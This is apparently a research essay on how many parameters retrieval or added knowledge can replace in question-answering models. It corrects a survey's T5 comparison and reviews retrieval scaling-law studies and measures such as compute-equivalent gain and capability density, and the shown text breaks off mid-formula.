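For Natural Questions, the survey takes the scores for the three smaller models from the final version and the score for T5-11B from the earlier one. T5 therefore seems to gain 4.1 points between 3B and 11B, when it gained 2.4 in one version and 2.2 in the other. The mix-up makes extra parameters look more useful than they were, which works against the survey's own argument. The WebQuestions scores match the earlier version, except for T5-3B's 34.4, which appears in neither version. "Entities as Experts", by Févry and colleagues, has the same four WebQuestions scores, so Zhen and colleagues may have copied them from there.

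The final version gives a fairer comparison, because developers of the rival systems also held out about a tenth of the training questions. Lewis and colleagues, for example, trained RAG on 79,169 examples from Natural Questions and held out 8,758. With the final scores, REALM's lead over T5-11B grows from 5.9 points to 7.8 on Natural Questions and hardly changes on WebQuestions, so correcting the table slightly strengthens the survey's case.

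### The rows that the survey left out

The survey's table omits T5 with salient span masking, and including it weakens the survey's case. Roberts and colleagues trained T5-11B this way for 100,000 steps, using the Wikipedia sentences that Guu and colleagues had prepared for REALM. This raised its final score on WebQuestions from 37.2% to 40.8%, and T5.1.1-XXL reached 42.8% with the same kind of training. Both models score higher than Entities as Experts. T5-11B is level with REALM, since the 0.1-point difference is two questions out of 2,032, and T5.1.1-XXL is two points ahead of REALM. RAG still scores higher than both T5 models.

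On Natural Questions, however, the two T5 models score 34.8% and 35.2%, more than five points below REALM and more than nine below RAG-Sequence.

Two of the papers behind the survey's table included the stronger baseline. Févry and colleagues listed it directly under T5-11B, with 43.5% on WebQuestions, and wrote that T5 "leapfrogs" their model with this training. On the official TriviaQA test, which the survey leaves out, they gave 61.6% for T5 and 53.4% for Entities as Experts. (Both T5 scores match those that Roberts and colleagues report for T5.1.1-XXL, although the row is labelled T5-11B.) Lewis and colleagues listed 44.7% on WebQuestions, from the earlier version. That is within a point of RAG, a gap too small to show which model is better on a test of this size. On TriviaQA, RAG-Sequence was well ahead with 68.0%.

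Zhen and colleagues count hiding names during training as a way to build a knowledge-enhanced model, so T5-11B with salient span masking is both large and knowledge-enhanced. Its score therefore doesn't show that having more parameters works better than adding knowledge. The model is also a counterexample to their remark that adding knowledge necessarily makes a model bigger, because this training adds no parameters.

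The omission matters because REALM and Entities as Experts were also trained to restore masked names. If they are compared with a T5 that lacks this training, everything the masking contributed is attributed to the index or the entity memory.

On TriviaQA, the masking helped T5-11B more than growing from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters had, according to *Studying Strategically* (2020), a paper about learning which words to hide.

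### Equivalent size on Natural Questions

To work out how much smaller REALM is than a T5 with the same score, we need REALM's equivalent size, the number of parameters a plain T5 would need to score 40.4% on Natural Questions. We can't just divide the parameter counts in the survey's table, because the models there have different scores. No T5 scores as high as REALM, so we have to estimate the equivalent size by extending the T5 trend.

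Suppose each doubling of T5 adds the same number of points, g, and let s be the score of T5-11B. Then

equivalent size = 11 billion × 2^((40.4 − s) / g)

T5-Base and T5-11B are log₂ 50 = 5.64 doublings apart. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Earlier scores | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from Base to 11B | 34.5 − 27.0 = 7.5 | 32.6 − 25.9 = 6.7 |
| Gain per doubling (g) | 7.5 / 5.64 = 1.33 | 6.7 / 5.64 = 1.19 |
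| Points still needed | 40.4 − 34.5 = 5.9 | 40.4 − 32.6 = 7.8 |
| Further doublings | 5.9 / 1.33 = 4.4 | 7.8 / 1.19 = 6.6 |
| Increase in size | 22 times | 95 times |
| Equivalent size | about 240 billion | about 1 trillion |

On these figures, REALM is about 700 or 3,000 times smaller than a T5 with the same score, so "30 times smaller" is a large underestimate. But neither the 700 nor the 3,000 is very reliable.

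The two estimates of equivalent T5 size differ by a factor of more than four, although the T5 scores behind them differ by less than two points, because the estimated size grows exponentially with REALM's score. On the final scores, one extra point for REALM multiplies the estimate by 1.8. With 3,610 test questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, which is enough to change the equivalent size by a factor of 2.5 in each direction. The estimates use REALM's score of 40.4%, from a version that Guu and colleagues pre-trained on news articles. The version they pre-trained on Wikipedia scored 39.2%, and using that score cuts the two estimates roughly in half, to 130 billion and 520 billion parameters.

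The second calculation also extends the line 6.6 doublings beyond T5-11B, further than the 5.6 doublings between the smallest and largest models the line is based on. The T5 models all trained on about a trillion tokens. With the same amount of text, a T5 with a trillion parameters would have one token per parameter, a twentieth of the ratio that worked best for Chinchilla, so it would probably score below the line.

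Then there is the choice of test. The same method gives these equivalent sizes on the two tests in the survey:

| System and test | Score | From earlier scores | From final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities as Experts, WebQuestions | 39.0 | 23 billion | 23 billion |
| REALM, WebQuestions | 40.7 | 52 billion | 48 billion |
| RAG-Token, WebQuestions | 45.5 | 500 billion | 360 billion |
| REALM, Natural Questions | 40.4 | 240 billion | 1 trillion |
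| RAG-Sequence, Natural Questions | 44.5 | 2 trillion | 11 trillion |

REALM is the same system in both of its rows apart from the fine-tuning, but T5 would need about 50 billion parameters to match its final score on one test and about twenty times as many on the other. The equivalent parameter count therefore depends on more than the model itself.

Changing the baseline affects the estimate just as much. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists Natural Questions scores for T5 with salient span masking at several sizes, including 30.4% for T5-Large, 33.2% for T5-3B and 36.6% for T5-11B. According to the site's *t5 small ssm nq* page, the fine-tuning used all the training questions, so these scores belong with the earlier version. From Large to 11B, scores rise by 1.6 points per doubling of parameters. A line through those two models reaches 40.4% at 56 billion parameters,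 instead of 240 billion. The estimate falls to 34 billion if the comparison uses the REALM trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of T5's masked sentences. Starting from T5-11B's final score of 34.8% and keeping the same slope puts 40.4% at about 120 billion.

So REALM's equivalent size on a single test can range from 34 billion to a trillion parameters, depending on choices that are all fairly defensible.

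Strict marking might matter more than any of these. When Roberts and colleagues checked one T5 model's answers by hand, its estimated accuracy rose 21 points, from 36.6% to 57.8%. In the EfficientQA competition, human judges raised the scores of the two best retrieval systems by only about 12 points. The checks used different rules and questions, so the nine-point difference is only suggestive. Still, it is larger than REALM's lead over T5-11B, and if even half of it arises because strict marking penalizes closed-book answers more, the trillion-parameter estimate falls to about 75 billion.

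REALM's result has little to do with its parameter count. Lee and colleagues' earlier open-book retrieval system is the same size but scores 33.3%, which corresponds to 17 billion parameters on the final T5 line. Guu and colleagues kept the same fine-tuning and improved only the pre-training, which by this measure multiplied the system's equivalent size by more than 60.

### Other differences between the models

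Even if all the scores were certain, the parameter column would be hard to interpret, because the models also differ in almost every other way.

The models learned from different text. For example, T5 trained mainly on web pages, and Entities as Experts only on Wikipedia. Training every model on the same text would remove this difference but could create a new handicap. When Roberts and colleagues trained a T5 from scratch on Wikipedia alone, for up to a trillion tokens, it did dramatically worse. They suspected that it overfitted because Wikipedia is too small for so much training.

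Guu and colleagues note that T5's original training also included more than 100,000 human-annotated reading-comprehension examples, which REALM did not use. These examples probably gave T5 little advantage, since the T5.1.1 models did about as well without them.

RAG's extra help, a retriever that had already learned from labelled passages, was more valuable. WebQuestions has only 3,418 training examples, so Lewis and colleagues started their WebQuestions model from the one they had fine-tuned on Natural Questions. (T5 might not have benefited from that kind of head start. Roberts and colleagues tried training it on all three question sets together and saw no discernible change on WebQuestions.)

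Lewis and colleagues tested how much RAG depends on its trained retriever by replacing it with ordinary keyword search. On the development questions, RAG-Sequence fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on Natural Questions and from 44.9% to 36.6% on WebQuestions. The lower scores are close to what plain T5-11B gets on the test questions, which suggests that RAG needed a trained retriever, as well as a searchable Wikipedia, to clearly outscore T5-11B.

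The survey's table omits weaker retrieval systems. Guu and colleagues list one, a BERT model with 110 million parameters that reads passages found by keyword search. It scores 17.7% on WebQuestions, ten points below T5-Base. The survey compares every size of T5 with three of the more successful knowledge-enhanced models, which is a reasonable way to show what adding knowledge can achieve but a poor guide to what it usually achieves.

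Another difference is that REALM and RAG are open-book models that can consult Wikipedia, and the parameter column leaves out the resources this requires. Entities as Experts has no such access, so it is the only one of the three comparable to T5 in this respect. It is also the one that T5 with salient span masking beats most clearly.

The form of the answer also matters. T5 and RAG write an answer, REALM copies one from a passage, and Entities as Experts picks one of a million entities. Févry and colleagues could match only 91% of the WebQuestions test answers to an entity, so their model cannot score above 91%, but it also can't invent a name. On a question about which *Doctor Who* villain several named actors had played, it correctly chose The Master, while T5 made up a "mr. daleks". But on a quiz question about the year of several events, including the death of Hirohito, T5 correctly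 wrote 1989, while Entities as Experts, which has no entry for individual dates of this kind, answered "1990s".

These examples also suggest that comparing models at the same score can mislead, because the models may answer different questions correctly. On the public TriviaQA questions, Entities as Experts scored 43.2% and T5-11B scored 42.3%. At least one of them was right on 55.9% of the questions. Both were right on about 30%, and each answered about another 13% that the other got wrong. T5 did worse when a question contained more names, while Entities as Experts did better. Someone with many questions about dates would have good reason to prefer T5.

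Finally, answering short factual questions is a narrow skill. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledge-enhanced model may do well at one task and fail at others. They report that ERNIE, an early example, scored about the same as BERT-base on GLUE, a set of general language tests, and that its developers concluded those tests need no added knowledge. A knowledge-enhanced model can also do worse than a plain one. Févry and colleagues used LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test, to compare their model with BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. Their model got 37.4% of one set of Wikidata facts right, and BERT-large got 32.3%. On everyday concepts, where the missing word might be "fly" or "happy", their model scored 10.7% and BERT-large scored 19.2%. Plain models they trained with the same masking also did badly on these questions, so the cause seems to be training on hidden names rather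 than the memory.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Févry and colleagues came close to a fair test with control models that the survey doesn't mention. They trained all the models below on the same Wikipedia passages and hid the same kinds of names. The first results column shows the percentage of hidden tokens that each model restored correctly. For perplexity, lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens restored | Perplexity | LAMA average |
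|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 12 layers | 110 million | 45.0 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| Plain, 24 layers | 340 million | 53.4 | 10.3 | 18.7 |
| Entity vectors used only at the end | 366 million | 45.0 | 19.3 | 17.4 |
| Entity memory, trained without hyperlinks | 366 million | 46.9 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Entities as Experts | 367 million | 56.9 | 11.0 | 20.0 |

Entities as Experts has 8% more parameters than the plain 24-layer model and does better on two of the three measures, but slightly worse on perplexity. If we draw a line through the two plain models, as we did for T5, its equivalent size is about 540 million parameters on restored tokens and 630 million on LAMA. Both are less than twice its actual size, whereas its equivalent size measured against T5 on WebQuestions was 23 billion.

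The two results come from different tasks, and a line through two points is a weak basis for an estimate, though this one extends by less than one doubling. Févry and colleagues give no question-answering scores for the plain models, so we can't tell how far the gap would close on WebQuestions. But much of the 23 billion probably comes from differences between T5 and the entity model in text, masking and answer format, and a smaller share from the memory.

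The table also shows how much labels can matter. Three of the models have nearly the same number of parameters, but their scores on restored tokens range from 45.0% to 56.9%. The memory adds two points when the model has to learn on its own which vector belongs to which name, and twelve when 17 million Wikipedia hyperlinks supply the matches. A plain T5 has no obvious use for those hyperlinks, so it is debatable whether they are an unfair advantage or part of the method. Either way, the parameter count doesn't include the work people did to make them.

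The memory could save computation. With a fast enough lookup, Entities as Experts would need little more computation than its 12 layers require to get results similar to those of the 24-layer model.

A full version of this test would train plain and knowledge-enhanced models on the same text with the same masking, and fine-tune them on the same questions. People would mark the answers, so that a model isn't penalised for using its own wording. Most importantly, both kinds of model would come in several sizes, chosen so that their scores overlap. The results would then show the difference in size at a given score without extrapolating past the largest T5. The comparison would cover more than one kind of test and report what else each model requires besides parameters.

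Until someone runs it, the most reliable comparison in the existing data is between models of the same size rather than the same score, because it needs no extrapolation. REALM has less than half as many parameters as T5-Large and beats it by 12 points on Natural Questions. Its lead is still 10 points when T5-Large has had salient span masking and more questions to train on. RAG-Sequence, which is also smaller than T5-Large, beats T5-Large without those additions by 16 points. No correction to the baseline comes close to closing these gaps. If parameters are limited, for example because the model has to fit on one graphics processor while the index sits in ordinary memory, retrieval gets far more correct answers out of them.

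Premise 3 therefore holds for REALM and RAG on Natural Questions, where both score above the best T5 result in either version, 37.9%. On WebQuestions it holds for RAG, though only by a thin margin against the earlier scores. For REALM and Entities as Experts, it holds there only if the T5 in the comparison was not trained to restore hidden names. "30 times smaller" is accurate as a ratio of trainable parameters between two particular systems, but the existing scores aren't enough to reliably estimate how many parameters added knowledge can replace in general.

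## How the gain from retrieval changes with model size and training

A ratio such as "30 times smaller" or "25× fewer parameters" holds generally only if retrieval is equivalent to the same multiple of parameters for every model, regardless of its size or how long it was trained. Borgeaud and colleagues reported something close to this for RETRO. At every size from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, adding retrieval helped about as much as multiplying the parameter count by ten.

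RETRO's gain stayed constant across model sizes when it was measured on predicting ordinary text. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) attributes RETRO's gains almost entirely to copying words that the test text shares with the retrieved text. A small model can probably copy about as well as a large one, so the constant gain may not carry over to answering questions.

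### A scaling law that includes retrieval

Singh and colleagues trained their own models, which let them vary size, training and retrieval separately. The models came in six sizes (30 million, 136 million, 233 million, 728 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters) and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The researchers also built searchable collections of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. In the main experiment, these collections contained only text the model had not trained on. For each question, the system put the five best-matching passages into the prompt.

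They fitted this formula to the results of each of nine tests:

L(N, D, R) = A/N^α + B/D^β + L₀ − C × N^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × ln(1 + ηR)

L is the perplexity of the correct answer, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the searchable collection, all in billions. The first three terms are Hoffmann's formula for a model without retrieval. The last term is the gain from retrieval, and it has four parts:

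- C sets the size of the gain for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 training tokens per parameter.
- N^(−δ) makes the gain depend on model size. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more. If it is negative, larger models gain more.
- (D/10N)^(−ζ) does the same for training. If ζ is positive, models with fewer training tokens per parameter gain more.
- ln(1 + ηR) is zero when there is nothing to search. Over the range that Singh and colleagues measured, each tenfold increase in the collection adds about the same amount.

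On Natural Questions, C is 0.0132, δ is 0.604, ζ is 0.258 and η is a million. With these values, retrieval from a billion-token collection lowers perplexity by 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 training tokens per parameter. With the same collection and the same training per parameter, the reduction is 0.73 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.09 for one with 3 billion. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text cuts its gain to 0.10, while giving it ten times as much text to search raises the gain only to 0.21.

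These are the exponents for all nine tests. The last column comes from a second fit that uses the percentage of wrong answers instead of perplexity.

| Test | δ, perplexity | ζ, perplexity | ζ, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.26 | – |
| SimpleQA | 0.81 | 0.39 | – |
| SciQ | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.75 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.73 | 0.16 | −0.60 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.34 | 0.10 | −0.47 |
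| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.82 |
| HellaSwag | 1.30 | 0.28 | −0.92 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| StrategyQA | −0.11 | −0.24 | – |

When the gain is measured by perplexity, smaller and less-trained models gain more from retrieval on seven of the nine tests, although the amount of training may have no effect on SciQ. HellaSwag has the highest δ, but its C is only 0.00013, so there is almost no gain to vary with size or training.

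The formula's predictions were off by 6.3% on average, compared with 7.0% for a simpler one in which every model gains the same amount. The improvement was modest but appeared on all nine tests. When one model size was left out of the fit, the formula predicted its results to within 5 to 8%, except for the smallest size, where the error was 33%. The fitted value of η means little because it was the highest value allowed on every test.

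The gain from retrieval can shrink with model size even if retrieval is always worth the same multiple of parameters, because multiplying a plain model's parameters by k lowers its perplexity by A/N^α × (1 − k^(−α)), which also shrinks as N grows. If training text grows in proportion to model size, that multiple falls as models grow only when δ is greater than α. This is the case on Natural Questions, where δ is 0.60 and α is 0.39, and on four other tests. But if every model trains on the same amount of text, larger models have fewer tokens per parameter, which raises their gain. On Natural Questions, this nearly cancels the effect of size, so the multiple stays about the same.

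### Why small models gain more by one measure and less by another

Perplexity here depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, but most users care whether the model picks that answer. When Singh and colleagues fitted the formula to the error rate on six multiple-choice tests, δ and ζ were negative on every test. By this measure, larger and more thoroughly trained models gain more from retrieval.

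Both results can be true. Suppose a system must choose whether the Danube or the Rhine flows through Vienna, and it retrieves a passage about the rivers of Europe.

| | Danube | Rhine | Perplexity of "Danube" | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no passage | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 | Rhine |
| Small model, with passage | 5% | 8% | 20 | Rhine |
| Large model, no passage | 30% | 33% | 3.3 | Rhine |
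| Large model, with passage | 45% | 25% | 2.2 | Danube |

The passage makes the correct answer 50 times as probable for the small model, which had given both rivers a very low probability. But it raises the probability of the Rhine, the wrong answer, by nearly the same factor, so the model still chooses the Rhine. For the large model, the correct answer becomes only 1.5 times as probable, which is enough to change its answer.

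The real data fit this explanation. As a check, Singh and colleagues used a third measure, the Brier loss, which depends on how the model divides its probability among the options. On five of the six tests, both effects had the same direction under the Brier loss as under the error rate. So the reversal appears as soon as probability is divided among the options, before the model picks one. The researchers didn't test why larger models are better at separating the right option from the wrong ones, but a larger model may understand the passage better.

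The result also limits what we can conclude from the perplexity figures for Natural Questions. Singh and colleagues left Natural Questions and SimpleQA out of the second fit because the percentage of exactly correct answers hardly changed on either. Retrieval made the right answers more probable, but these small models did not give them much more often.

### How much text to search, and whether it has to be new

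Most of the gain in perplexity comes from a small collection. In the median case, a collection with one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain Singh and colleagues observed, so a model with 1 billion parameters needed only about a billion tokens to get that gain. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, found a similar pattern in exact-match scores. They gave models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters up to 12 batches of about 22 million web pages each. On Natural Questions, the first batch let a model correctly answer 16 to 21% of the questions it had got wrong without retrieval, and the second batch added only another 3 to 4%.

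Retrieval also helps when the model has already trained on the text. When Singh and colleagues let their three largest models search their own training text, the gain was 72 to 92% as large as the gain from unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was greatest for models with little training and mostly disappeared as training increased. This fits the storage experiments, in which models recalled a fact reliably only after training on it many times. A model that has trained on a page once may retain little of it and can still benefit from retrieving it.

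To compare searchable text with training text, Singh and colleagues calculated how many training tokens a plain model would need to match each model with retrieval. If that number is D′, each searchable token replaces

σ = (D′ − D) / R

training tokens. On Natural Questions, σ was 0.23 for models with one training token per parameter, 2.7 for those with 10 and 13.6 for those with 100. Across the tests, it typically passed 1 at about five training tokens per parameter, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 6.4. Most models in practical use are well beyond that point. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter and T5-11B had about 90.

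σ rises with training even though the gain in perplexity falls, because additional training helps a well-trained model even less than retrieval does. σ can therefore be very large on a test where training text makes little difference. On CommonsenseQA it was 678 even for models with one training token per parameter. Lowering the B/D^β term by a tenth takes 3.4 times as much training text on that test, compared with 1.35 times on Natural Questions. REALM's equivalent size was unreliable for the same reason.

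### What a token of searchable text costs

The break-even point of five tokens per parameter is based on the amount of text, not computation. Singh and colleagues turned passages into vectors with an encoder of 8 billion parameters, larger than any model they trained. Encoding a token takes about 16 billion operations, while training the 3-billion-parameter model on a token takes about 18 billion. Training the 30-million-parameter model on a token takes only 0.18 billion, so adding a token to the collection takes nearly 90 times as much computation as training on it. For that model, encoding its largest collection took 12 times the computation of its longest training run.

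Retrieval also increases the computation needed to answer each question. By Singh and colleagues' estimates, encoding a 128-token question and processing five long passages takes about 30 trillion operations with the 3-billion-parameter model, around 40 times as many as processing the question alone. After about 45 million questions, the extra computation would exceed that used to train the model. Storage is a smaller problem, since the compressed index for 20 billion tokens takes up about 4 GB and the text up to 80 GB.

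A better or more efficient search component could change these figures, but Singh and colleagues tested only one in the main experiment, always with five passages. It often found passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Sometimes a single detail in a passage changed a model's answer. Asked how old someone must be to buy a BB gun, one model answered 5 without retrieval and 18 after reading a passage about age limits. When the researchers put the correct answer into the search query, to imitate nearly perfect search, scores improved on factual questions but hardly at all on school maths problems.

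### Larger collections

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a searchable collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, 70 times the largest that Singh and colleagues used. It combined web pages with books, scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. They used existing models and put three retrieved passages before each question. These are the scores of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

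| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On Natural Questions, retrieving from Wikipedia alone worked as well as retrieving from the full collection, which is hundreds of times larger. This is unsurprising, because annotators took the answers from Wikipedia, but it shows that the relevance of the text can matter more than the amount.

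Shao and colleagues saw no clear levelling off as they enlarged the collection. This conflicts with the 91% figure less than it seems to, because 91% is a share of the gain from the largest collection tried, and the logarithm in the formula never levels off. If we extend the Natural Questions curve to 1.4 trillion tokens, a billion tokens provide only about two-thirds of the gain for a model with 1 billion parameters, though this extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

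With 100 billion tokens to search, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model did as well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions as the 12-billion-parameter model did without retrieval. The encoder had 177 million parameters, so training the small model and encoding the collection took about a twelfth of the computation needed to train the large one. But at 16 bits per number, the passage vectors would take up roughly 460 GB, compared with 24 GB for the large model's parameters. Shao and colleagues didn't work out the best way to use computation when answering questions.

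The 12-to-one ratio does not hold for exam questions. All the Pythia models scored close to chance on MMLU, with or without retrieval. Retrieval improved the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but not enough to beat the 13-billion-parameter version, so it was worth less than a doubling in size. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model learns to extract simple answers from a passage early in training, but that reasoning from passages takes a more capable model. Even simple extraction may be unreliable in small models, according to *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), though its evidence comes mostly from heavily compressed ones.

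### Larger models

The best evidence on larger models comes from Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models on public datasets with about 20 tokens per parameter, then let each model search the same datasets. To express the gain from retrieval as training compute, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the models' MMLU scores without retrieval. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without retrieval would need to match each model's score with retrieval.

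With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size. Each size ratio in the last column is therefore the square root of the compute ratio.

| Parameters | MMLU, no retrieval | MMLU, with retrieval | Compute ratio | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
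| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

These size ratios are far below 25 or 30, and they mostly fall as the models grow. The last ratio is the least certain, because a plain model would need more compute than any of the plain models used to match the largest model's score. The ratios also leave out the compute needed for searching and reading.

Retrieval removes 23% of the wrong answers at every model size. Larger models make fewer errors to begin with, so the gain in points falls steadily, from 11.9 for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. Someone deciding how large a model to train would look at the gain in points.

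Fang and colleagues checked whether the models were just finding the test questions in the data, which contains 14% of MMLU. Removing documents that overlapped with the questions barely changed the results. The gain also did not depend much on text the models had not seen in training. On MMLU, searching a random sample the size of a model's training text worked about as well as searching everything, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding for much smaller models.

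Larger models gained more accuracy from retrieval in Singh and colleagues' study, where the largest model had 3 billion parameters, and less in Fang and colleagues' study, where the smallest had 6.4 billion. The gain in multiple-choice accuracy may rise with size as models get better at using the passages, then fall once they have few errors left to correct. Nobody has yet tested this with one set of models across the whole range.

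The pattern is different when models write their own answers. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, going from one batch of web pages to 12 raised the exact-match score on Natural Questions by 8.4 points for the smallest model and 5.2 for the largest. On TriviaQA, the 0.6-billion-parameter model needed ten batches to match the 1.7-billion-parameter model with one, while the 4-billion-parameter model needed only two to match the 8-billion-parameter model with one. This is partly because the larger model is nearly three times the size of the smaller one in the first pair, but only twice the size in the second.

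The gain from retrieval can depend more on the kind of question than on the size of the model. Fang and colleagues used retrieval to raise the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 71.6% to 77.7% on MMLU and from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a 1.3-billion-parameter model with retrieval did about as well on PopQA, a set of factual questions, as GPT-3, which is 135 times its size.

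Much of this variation probably depends on which facts a model has already learned. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) sorts questions by how common the subject and the fact are. Retrieval helped models of every size when both were rare, but only small models needed it when both were common, because larger ones had already learned the answers. Knowledge prompts showed a similar split between TriviaQA and questions about obscure entities.

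## Equivalent size over time and in forecasts

The number of parameters retrieval is worth depends on the model, its training and the questions. Forecasters still convert improvements into parameters or training compute, because test scores are hard to compare directly. Nobody can say, for example, whether going from 85% to 90% on a maths test is a bigger advance than going from 40% to 45% on a law exam. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Parameters and arithmetic operations do have constant units, so a forecaster can ask how much larger a plain model would have to be, or how much more training compute it would need, to get the same score. REALM's equivalent size in T5 parameters was calculated the same way.

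### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a search engine. They defined the compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Train a plain model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its score, p.
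2. Measure the score p* of a model that has the same training compute and also the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a plain model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

One of their examples is RETRO, whose developers also added retrieval to finished models with a little extra training. All the models had processed the same number of tokens, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters. On a test made from Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval beat a plain model with 7.5 billion, a gain of about 43. On ordinary web pages, it beat a plain model with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 8. On two other tests, retrieval made almost no difference, so the gain was about 1.

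Even the figure of 43 is rough. The small model was trained on about 2,400 tokens per parameter, which is a very inefficient use of compute, so the comparison doesn't meet the condition in step 1. RETRO's database also contained some text that overlapped with the Wikipedia test.

Other improvements vary just as much from test to test, and some of them make every answer more expensive:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
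|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (a model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; over 7 on question answering; none on translation | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and picking the best | Over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | Unchanged |

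Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and had little confidence in any single figure. In one case they drew the line from only two models and got a gain of about 400. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one with five times the training compute, because extra training usually helps with many tasks.

### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, applied the same idea to parameters. They wanted to know how quickly small models were catching up with large ones. A model's effective parameter size, N̂, is their name for its equivalent size, and its capability density is

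ρ = N̂ / N

where N is its actual number of parameters. A density of 2 means that a reference model would need twice as many parameters to get the same score.

To find N̂, they ran the two-step method of forecasting scores in reverse. They first trained six small reference models and fitted Hoffmann's formula, without the constant E, to the loss on the correct answers to test questions:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

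They fitted the S-shaped curve from loss to score with the help of larger finished models. Working backwards from a score to a loss, L̂, then gives the size:

N̂ = ((L̂ − b/D₀^β) / a)^(−1/α)

D₀ is the amount of text the hypothetical reference model trains on. It has to be fixed, and Xiao and colleagues chose a trillion tokens.

Google's Gemma-2-9B has 9 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so its effective size is roughly 27 billion parameters. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. Xiao and colleagues also note that in February 2024, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM did about as well as Mistral-7B, which had come out four months earlier with nearly three times as many parameters.

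The Densing Law is a line fitted to the densest open model at each date:

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

In the 2024 paper, which covers 29 models, maximum density doubles about every 3.3 months. The journal version, which covers 51 models released up to April 2025, puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025). At that rate, density rises almost elevenfold in a year.

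Density does not account for the compute used to train a model. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth in density to more and better training text. The first Llama models were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By Hoffmann's formula, with the re-fitted constants, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens should have the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Its density would be 2.9 without any improvement in design or text quality, but training it would take five times as much compute as training the larger model. Both the smaller model and its training text are far outside the range where the formula fit well, so these numbers are only illustrative. Sturb and LawrenceC raise the same objection in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, asking whether the law might simply reflect developers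 using more and more compute to train small models.

### When the conversion breaks down

Both methods need a reference curve, and different curves give different results. If Xiao and colleagues had set D₀ at 15 trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model in the example above would have a density of 1 instead of 2.9. Their largest reference model had 828 million parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens. Estimating Gemma-2-9B's effective size at 27 billion parameters therefore requires extrapolating the loss formula to a model 33 times larger, trained on 20 times as much text.

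The score also has to keep rising with size, and near the top of an S-shaped curve it hardly does. If the curve runs from 0 to 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as large a drop in loss as going from 50% to 55%, so the result on a single ambiguous question can change the equivalent size a great deal. For a good enough score, the formula for N̂ has no solution, because even an infinitely large reference model trained on a trillion tokens would do worse. Davidson and colleagues had a similar problem with AI agents that carry out chemistry experiments. A plain language model can't do these experiments at any size, so they gave no figure for the compute-equivalent gain.

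A single ratio may not hold for other tests or model sizes, whether the method is retrieval or something else. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, usually helps large models more than small ones.

### Do small models catch up in factual knowledge?

If the Densing Law applied to facts, a small model released in 2026 would know as much as a model many times its size from 2023. Li tested this with his probes, the questions about increasingly obscure facts. He took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

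score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

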